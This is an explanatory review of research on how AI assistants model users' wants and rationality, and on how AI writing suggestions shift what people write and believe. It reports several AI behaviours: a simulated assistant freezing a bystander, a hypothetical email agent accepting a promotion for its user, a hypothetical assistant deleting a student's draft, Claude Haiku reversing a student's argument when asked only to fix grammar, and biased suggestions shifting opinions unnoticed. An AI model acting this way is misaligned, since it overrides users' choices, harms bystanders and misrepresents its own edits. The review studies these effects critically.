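Empower works without information about what the programmer is trying to do. The language model that measures predictability isn't given the problem they are solving. But text is only predictable relative to someone's expectations. As Ellis and colleagues acknowledge, an exact calculation would require the true probabilities of what the human will type, which they don't have, so they use a language model trained largely on human text as a substitute. Even the programs in the training data came from Gemma, not people. Empower therefore needs no model of the individual user, but it relies on a model of people in general to determine which of the user's decisions count as real choices.

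This is mostly harmless in programming. Programmers tend to write routine code in similar ways, tests catch many mistakes, and rejecting a suggestion takes only a moment. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to be useful for writing too, and for agents that automatically take actions the user would predictably take. Suppose such an agent handles email for the woman who has been offered a promotion. If most people in her position accept, an acceptance is the predictable reply, and the agent may write it for her. It would treat the most important decision of her year as routine because other people usually make it the same way. Learning from her own past would help with her habits, but if she has accepted every promotion so far, accepting would look even more predictable.

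Asking for advice causes the opposite problem, because Empower stops where a real choice begins, which is where she wants help. An assistant could reasonably give her the relevant facts without a recommendation, as some human advisers do. But it would still have to decide which facts are relevant, and a rule about predictable text can't determine whether to put her father's health before her pension. The coding results are good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right place, but weak evidence that the same rule would find that place in a conversation about someone's life.

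Her decision also affects other people, whom both approaches can neglect. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helps one user on a small grid while a bystander pursues their own goals. They tested four sets of abilities for the assistant, each on 100 random layouts. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that maximised the user's information-theoretic empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27–56% of layouts, and one that inferred the user's goals reduced it in 49–96%.

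The figures of 27% and 96% both come from the condition in which the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop movements it treated as interference. The other assistant modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it already allowed for the movements and had less reason to stop them. If so, a crude assumption about how people behave protected the bystander by accident. When the researchers gave the bystander's information-theoretic empowerment equal weight in the objective, bystanders did better in about half of the layouts where they had lost out, but the user achieved less. The researchers found no obvious way to decide how much weight each person's interests should get.

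### Norms, and what people want from an AI

People settle many such conflicts with norms. In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues propose that much human behaviour comes from completing a pattern instead of calculating consequences. They suggest that people ask, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, and that the approval and disapproval of others keep the pattern in place. What is appropriate differs between friends, family and the office, and it changes over time. It also differs between uses of AI, so a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service agent.

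If this is right, an assistant can behave acceptably without knowing anyone's deepest values. It has to recognise what kind of situation it is in, how the people involved are related and what their group expects of them. This requires less than understanding human values in general, but the expectations vary from group to group. In a letter of condolence, saying that the dead person is in a better place will comfort some families and offend others. Language models also work by completing patterns, which suits them to the task but makes them likely to supply whichever norm was most common in their training, unless something in the conversation points to another.

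Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with their objective would tend to follow social norms without separate rules for doing so, because the calculation of human power can include what people expect of one another. The argument is based on theory and stylised situations, and it holds only if the AI's model of behaviour includes the norms of the people it deals with.

People from different cultures differ in what they want from AI as well as in how they expect others to behave. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Xiao Ge and colleagues (2024) surveyed European American, African American and Chinese respondents about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it, and they were more likely to prefer AI with the capacity to influence. African American respondents resembled both other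 groups. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and two surveys can't establish what whole populations want.

Even so, the finding raises a difficulty for an assistant that maximises information-theoretic empowerment. Wanting less control over an AI is different from wanting fewer options in life, but some people would rather share control, and empowerment measures only the effect of a person's own actions. If the woman wanted to decide about her father's care with her brother, the assistant would count every decision she let him influence as a loss.

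## Why the model of people comes out wrong, and in which directions

An assistant that infers what people want from their behavior has to assume something about how well they pursue it. If that assumption is wrong, the assistant will misread them, and even perfect data about their behavior may not reveal the mistake. Language models also introduce other errors, several of which researchers have measured.

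### One behaviour, many possible wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what they want, and a planner $p$, which is their way of pursuing it, including all their skill, habits and biases. Together they produce a policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

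$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. They could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

Take a man who resolves every morning to eat well and orders dessert every night. At least four pairs fit him:

| What he wants | How he pursues it | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Dessert, and the pleasure of making resolutions | Perfectly rationally | Ordering the dessert |
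| Good health | Sensibly in the morning, weakly in the evening | Steering him away from dessert |
| Never to resolve anything and never to eat dessert | Perfectly anti-rationally, always choosing what he wants least | Preventing both |
| Nothing | By habits that ignore his wants | Nothing in particular |

All four predict exactly the same behaviour. The general proof is that any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs $\pi$. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the man would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't settle it either, because his answer is more behaviour, which a planner can account for as politeness or self-deception.

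Armstrong and Mindermann also show how badly an assistant could go wrong, using an earlier result about unreliable reward signals. Regret is how much worse a course of action turns out, by a given reward function, than the best one available. If the assistant follows policy $\pi_a$, then

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_a, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function fits all the behaviour it has seen and gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the assistant only decides whether to order the dessert, and the outcome the man prefers scores 1 and the other −1. Always ordering risks a regret of 2, and so does never ordering. Tossing a coin scores 0 on average, so the expected regret is 1 whichever outcome he prefers. The bound means that no policy has a better worst case, even if the assistant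 has seen all of the man's behaviour.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Any pair that fits the man has to generate his policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The explanations "he wants nothing and does what he does" and "in every situation, he wants exactly the action he takes" each add only a few lines to that program. The explanation that he is weak-willed has to specify much more, such as how weak his will is, and when. People's biases involve many such details. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

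The simplest explanations are therefore likely to be the empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. But even without the conjecture, reversing both the wants and the planner, like changing 3 and 4 to −3 and −4, adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a man who wants to be healthy from one who wants to be ill and is very bad at it.

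### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People nevertheless judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One might be that a resolution made calmly is better evidence of what someone wants than a choice made with the menu open. This would favour weakness of will as the explanation for the man's desserts. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI learn the rest from data.

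One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite wants lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show which was true, provided its variables meant what their names suggested. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what the processes in her brain mean.

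In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. An AI that instead attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasure might infer the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

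The team still had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to rational or the AI already knows what they want in some of the tasks. In simulated navigation tasks, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network that represented the planner was imprecise, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

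A chatbot has to get its normative assumptions from the human text, raters' choices and developers' principles used to train it. Text is full of judgements about who is being stubborn, naive or short-sighted, but these judgements vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Judgements also vary within a culture. In another experiment, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

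The woman with the job offer might be inclined to refuse because her father expects her to live nearby. An assistant could put his expectation into her reward function and conclude that she values duty, or put it into her planner and conclude that she really wants the career but guilt is distorting her judgement. What she says is consistent with both readings. People who regard independence from one's parents as a sign of maturity would consider the second reading common sense, and a model that learned mainly from their writing would probably adopt it. The assistant would then help her overcome one of her own values. This is an inference from the theorem, not an experimental finding.

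### What errors in the model of people cost

No model of people will be exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error about what someone wants. Most research on this starts by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is how good the action is for the person and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose well. If $\beta$ is 1, people choose an option about seven times as often as one worth 2 points less.

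Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and the illusion of control. They had programmed what each simulated person wanted, so they could check whether a robot inferred it correctly. When the robot was told the kind and degree of irrationality, irrational people's wants were often easier to infer than rational people's. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of wants, a driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify the right set. One who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none, because the sensible manoeuvre was the same for all four sets.

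The robot's inferences were far worse when it treated a biased person as noisily rational, and could be worse than its starting guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they can't see a larger one farther off, and the robot concludes that they like the small one nearly as much as the large one. The wrong model did much more harm than the irrationality itself. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than the standard assumption of noisy rationality. These results come from small artificial worlds, but they suggest that missing a bias is a bigger problem for an assistant than measuring it imprecisely.

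Mathematical results are more divided. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce more than half the largest possible error in the inferred wants. Their construction is contrived, though, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the AI happened to observe. Under an extra condition, they prove a reassuring bound:

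$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average squared gap between the inferred wants $\tilde\theta$ and the true wants $\theta^*$. The right side measures the difference between the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, so halving the error in the model halves the bound. The constant $c$ comes from the condition, which roughly excludes someone who switches from chocolate to vanilla when the chocolate improves. The same pattern appeared with recordings of real people playing a simple spacecraft-landing game.

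Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that the squared gap is a poor measure because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. They compare the rankings instead. By their measure, an error in $\beta$ does no harm, but even a tiny error in the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward the later it comes, can make the inferred wants very wrong.

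For example, if someone values tomorrow's money at 99% of today's, receiving $990,000 today and paying back $1,000,000 tomorrow is worth nothing to them, because the two cancel out. At 98%, the same deal is worth $10,000. Adding such deals to a reward function therefore changes behaviour at 98% but not at 99%. Because the sums can be as large as you like, the deals can outweigh everything else the person wants.

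Skalse and Abate's theorem covers every conceivable reward function, including ones that no human has, and they suggest that excluding some might avoid the problem. The theorem shows that there is no guarantee, but it doesn't estimate the typical error. Still, the discount rate matters for ordinary advice, because whether someone should save, study or give up smoking depends in large part on how much they care about the future.

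### Expecting people to be too rational

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models predict people will choose. It used 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset, each a choice between two gambles that at least 15 people had answered. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, reproduces one problem from the dataset. Machine A has a 95% chance of paying $26, and otherwise the player loses $1. Machine B has a 95% chance of paying $21, and otherwise pays $23. A pays $24.65 on average and B $21.10, but B never pays less than $21.

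The models had to predict a participant's choice. The table shows how closely the predictions they made after step-by-step reasoning matched the option with the higher expected value (average payoff) and people's actual choices.

| Model | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
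| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's own choices correlated only 0.48 with expected value. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier and matched neither people's choices nor expected value well. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the participants were monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

In a second task, the models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Because people share this assumption, the error is hard for a user to notice. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the text that models learn from. An assistant that assumes people choose rationally would take the man's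 nightly dessert as good evidence that he wants dessert.

Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality, and someone who prefers Machine B may just dislike losing. The participants were American online workers, who may not represent people in general.

Those models are now old. Evidence about newer ones mostly concerns their own choices. These are a rough guide to how they would predict people's choices, since Liu and colleagues found similar results whether a model predicted a participant or played one. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-4o mini took the gamble in 83% of the trials where the gamble had the higher expected value, and in 54% of those where it had the lower. GPT-5.2 did so in 99% and 3%. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise found that models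 move towards maximising expected value when they reason before answering. The small model they studied most closely showed little of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

In a wide range of experiments, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered more like humans on tasks about preferences, but often answered rationally on those about beliefs. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated a forecasting experiment in which people overreact to new data when conditions are stable and underreact when they are unstable. The models showed both biases but reacted less than people throughout, so they were closer to the right answer than people in stable conditions and farther from it in unstable ones.

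A model can also respond as a person would, but for different reasons. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. All the models chose the premium version more often when the purchase was framed as a treat, on average more than twice as often. People shift in the same direction.

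According to the theory the researchers tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. To check the models for both changes, the researchers slightly varied prices and descriptions for the ten whose probabilities they could read. Only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. No people answered these questions, so the models were compared with a theory of human choice. If the theory is right, though, an assistant may predict shoppers well in familiar cases and badly when prices change.

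### Whose lives count as normal

Psychologists have long drawn most of their participants from WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) populations. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers to psychological tests most resembled those of people from such societies. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another early audit, which compared five GPT models with international values surveys and found that all five expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The skew varies between models. Of the five in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to WEIRD values, while BLOOM, a multilingual model, and Alibaba's Qwen were further from them.

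These audits mostly asked models survey questions, which may not predict the advice they give. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) instead used ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, an eldest child who wants to move abroad, and a manager who is making a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for simulated users in ten countries. The prompts were in English or the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with each country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question.

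The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85 points), followed by India (0.82). It was also large for questions about a woman's career after marriage (1.85) and arranged marriage (about 1.8). But the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers on challenging a manager.

The result for Nigeria is weaker than it looks. By design, a third of the Nigerian prompts were in English and named no country, so nothing in them indicated that the user was Nigerian. Without Nigeria, the pattern is less clearly one of Western advice for non-Western users, because Germans also received advice 0.68 points more individualist than their survey answers. The models' advice may be more individualist than the views of most populations, including Western ones. Or the two scales may not be comparable, since a judge's score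 for advice about an arranged marriage measures something different from a country's average view of divorce. The two judges' scores also correlated only moderately (0.58).

For Japan, the error went the other way, and the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as hierarchical and group-minded. That is plausible, but the gap also depends on the survey questions, which cover subjects such as divorce and religion. By this measure, Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States.

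If the stereotype is real, telling an assistant where you come from may replace one wrong assumption with another. When the prompt named the country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's.

Advice based on what is normal in a country is not necessarily good for someone who lives there. A woman who asks an AI about an arranged marriage may be asking because she disagrees with her family, and an assistant that gave her the average view in her country would serve her badly. The audits are evidence that models have a default, but weaker evidence that any particular piece of advice was wrong. The same default can also affect what people write with an assistant's help, as the next section describes.

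### Too little variety

A model can be right about the average person but wrong about how much people differ. Liu and colleagues planned to ask the models for each prediction once per participant, using a setting that normally makes answers vary. But when the models reasoned step by step, they gave the same answer every time to each problem in a random sample of 1,000, so the researchers asked for each prediction only once. If 60% of people choose the safer machine and a model predicts that choice for everyone, it is wrong about the other 40%.

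*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that simulated societies were more cooperative and more homogeneous than human ones. Preference training may contribute, because it can turn a modest majority among raters into a nearly uniform answer.

Trying to correct the model by telling it what sort of person to imagine can produce a caricature. Frightened people tend to avoid risk but may still gamble if the payoff is large enough. When Tak and colleagues prompted a model to act even mildly afraid, it never gambled. Adding fear directly to the model's activations gave more human-like results, though less reliably. A prompt can therefore make two imagined groups differ while making everyone within each group the same. An assistant told that a user is anxious, or Japanese, may then treat them as a typical anxious or Japanese person.

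### Models built to predict behaviour

Researchers have also trained language models specifically to predict people. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on plain-language records of psychology experiments to predict what each participant did next.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, reports Centaur's results on the two-step task, in which some people plan ahead using the structure of the game and others repeat whatever paid off last time. Centaur's average score for predicting new participants was 0.51, where lower is better and guessing between two options scores 0.69. This corresponds to giving the choices people made a probability of about 60%. When Centaur played the task, it also reproduced the human mixture of planners, repeaters and people in between. So a language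 model can learn human variety if it trains on records of what individuals did. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) also aims to capture human variety, in economic games.

Critics mostly dispute what Centaur's predictions mean. *Taming the Centaur(s)* points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead, even though it reproduces the behaviour of people who do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would fit almost any data with some regularity, human or not, and so models behaviour without modelling cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that Centaur works across all areas of human behaviour.

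To build a digital twin of someone, developers give a language model that person's interview or earlier answers and have it predict their answers to new questions. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. They judged the twins' accuracy against how consistently the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later, which is a sensible standard because nobody is perfectly consistent.

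Most assistants know much less than that about a user, and predictions based on so little information can be wrong. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of participants in lottery games. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants made. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models predicted that people would choose mainly by average payoff. A developer therefore can't correct the error by adjusting every prediction in the same direction.

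Better prediction would fix many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because their proof starts with an observer who already predicts the person perfectly. A flawless version of Centaur would predict that the man will order dessert tonight. An assistant using that prediction would still need some other reason to decide whether to order the dessert for him or remind him of what he said that morning.

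## How suggested text changes what people write and believe

A writing assistant's assumptions about people reach the user through the text it suggests. Autocomplete offers a likely next phrase, and a chatbot can write a whole draft. The assistant tends to suggest text that was common in its training data or that raters scored highly. The user accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion, then presents whatever remains as their own writing.

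Suppose the woman with the job offer begins an email to her manager with "Thank you for the offer. I am". An assistant that predicts people will welcome promotions will probably suggest "excited to accept". She can delete this, but she then has to reject wording already on the screen, perhaps before she has worked out what she wanted to say.

### Judging suggestions instead of finding ideas

In the classical account of writing, people search their memory for ideas, put them into words and then evaluate the result. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found that autocomplete puts evaluation first. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media, and replayed each person's session to help them remember it. Suggestions appeared when someone stopped typing for about two seconds, often before they had finished thinking.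 The writers read each suggestion, considered whether they agreed, and often built on it if they did. They felt in full control because they could have changed any of the text.

Agreement is a weak test, though, because people agree with many sentences they would never have thought of writing. The woman may well agree that the promotion is a great opportunity, even if that isn't what matters most to her. Once the sentence is in her email, the next one has to follow from it.

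Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions. Finished essays were more likely to cover a topic if the suggestions had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that the writer had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. Experiments that randomly assign suggestions to writers avoid this problem.

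### Writing in another culture's style

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time. Although the researchers gave it no cultural instructions, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

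Both groups wrote faster with the assistant, which supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without the assistant to 0.54 with it.

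This alone doesn't show that the Indians moved towards American writing, because any two people who take half their text from the same program will sound more alike. The researchers therefore compared people who used the assistant with people from the other country who didn't. Indians with the assistant were closer to unassisted Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans with it were closer to unassisted Indians by 0.12. The claim that the Indians moved towards American writing rests largely on the gap between these two small effects. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote all the essays, so the results look more certain than they are.

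The leave requests are better evidence that style changed as well as subject matter, because they mention no foods or festivals. A simple classifier identified the writer's country from these emails with 83% accuracy when people wrote alone. When they wrote with the assistant, its accuracy fell to 60%, compared with the roughly 55% it could have scored by always predicting "India". Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the assistant reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

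Some detail also disappeared. One Indian who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi. An essay written with the assistant mentioned the lamps and fireworks but not the worship, and ended on happiness and warmth. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with the assistant named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without it, though these numbers are too small to show that anyone's choice changed.

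### Whole drafts

A full draft determines more of an email than autocomplete's phrase-by-phrase suggestions do, including how it opens, what it apologises for and how firmly it asks. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language, asking a favour, disagreeing with a decision or refusing a task. Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two they could request a draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted apologies, hedges, polite forms of request and similar markers per 100 words. When writing alone, Japanese participants used more of these markers than Americans did.

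| Writers | Style of draft | Change in markers per 100 words | Share of final email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Direct | 3.70 fewer | 87% |
| Japanese | Indirect | 0.23 more | 90% |
| American | Direct | 0.53 fewer | 95% |
| American | Indirect | 4.90 more | 94% |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts are more disruptive when they clash with the writer's culture. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that nearly all of each email came from the draft. Every email therefore ended up in the draft's style, and people whose own style was furthest from it changed the most. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the draft that clashed with their habits, but they didn't rewrite nearly enough of it to restore their own manners.

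In ordinary use the shift would probably be smaller. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts that differed most, and they found that models wrote much more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English. The results also cover only people who requested both drafts, who made up 97% of the Japanese participants and 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who never requested a draft said they wanted the email to be genuine.

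### Changes of meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a chatbot changes what people argue in their writing. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and the others had it write much of the essay. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without a chatbot. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

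The study randomly assigned access to a chatbot, but participants decided how much to rely on it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the chatbot write for them, and their essays might have been neutral without it. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than a randomised trial normally provides.

The second part of the study avoids this problem by giving the same essays to people and to models. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made large changes, mostly in the same direction, and often made the essays more favourable to self-driving cars. Even when the researchers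 asked for minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, which removed much of the first person.

One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the student's conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense. A student who skimmed the result for spelling could easily have missed the change.

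Students had no chance to reject these edits, so the comparison shows what models propose, which may differ from what people would submit. The general measure of change is also imprecise. It compares lists of numbers that depend on vocabulary as well as argument, so rewording an essay can produce a large measured change even if the essay's position stays the same.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether professionals are more careful by examining peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference that prohibited AI-written reviews. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. The AI reviews commented more often on reproducibility and scalability and less often on clarity. They also gave higher scores. The difference is a full point in the study's abstract but only 0.3 in its results, where the averages are 4.43 for AI reviews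 and 4.13 for human reviews.

### More neutral or more extreme

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found a shift away from neutrality in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. A model received the rating, the list or the paragraph and wrote its own paragraph, which the person could then edit until it reflected their view. People changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

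About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, they judged the AI versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative than the same writers' own paragraphs. The AI versions also made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. These distortions were largest when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from, but they remained when it had the whole paragraph and was asked only to improve it.

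The two studies' results probably differ because the models had different information about the writer's position. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the models always had some indication of that position and produced fluent arguments for it. A chatbot asked for an essay about money and happiness may have no such indication, and so covers both sides. If this is right, there is no general drift towards the middle. Someone with a mild opinion may come across as a firm supporter if they tell the model what they think, or as undecided if they don't.

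In a further experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones did. Nearly all of this difference came from the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across. When AI had changed that impression little, the assisted paragraphs were no more persuasive than the unassisted ones.

### Changes of opinion

Suggested text can change writers' opinions as well as their writing. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier experiments by Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text leaned positive, and more negative ones when it leaned negative. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, then tested whether such suggestions also affect what people believe. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether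 social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set to argue for one side. The assistant's view influenced the writers' posts, which 500 independent judges evaluated, and their answers to a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a 1-to-5 scale, than those who wrote without them. About three-quarters of the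 people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The shift also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions. This group was self-selected, but that is unlikely to explain the result, since people who reject every suggestion are, if anything, more likely to disagree with the assistant.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* gives the researchers' explanation that users in effect write the biased views themselves, and that writing a view can change one's attitude. This would explain their finding that suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments that people only read. But it can't explain the effect on people who used none of the suggested words. Bhat and colleagues' interviews offer a better explanation for this group, because a writer who rejects a suggested sentence has still read it and considered whether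 it is true while forming their own view.

These experiments show that suggestions can change opinions, but not how much ordinary suggestions change them. The researchers made their assistants argue for one side throughout, which a commercial assistant would rarely do. Bhat and colleagues reply that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer, so the same process occurs even when nobody intends it. That is a fair point, but the effect on opinion could be much smaller when the suggestions don't all favor the same side. The experiments also measured opinions after a single piece of writing, so they provide little evidence about how long a shift lasts.

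Suggested text can backfire even when it is well intended. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes research on suggestions designed to counter gender stereotypes, for example by emphasising a woman's confidence and analytical ability when someone writes about her as a job candidate. Participants became less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. Changing her description did not change the norms by which people judged her, which fits a well-known pattern of people penalising women for assertiveness.

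### Why warnings fail

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried telling people about the bias, both before and after the writing task, but "nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Röttger and colleagues had a similar result when they showed 669 new writers a notice that AI tends, for example, to make political opinions seem more extreme. The writers had to acknowledge the notice twice, but they edited no more of the AI text and were no less likely to prefer it.

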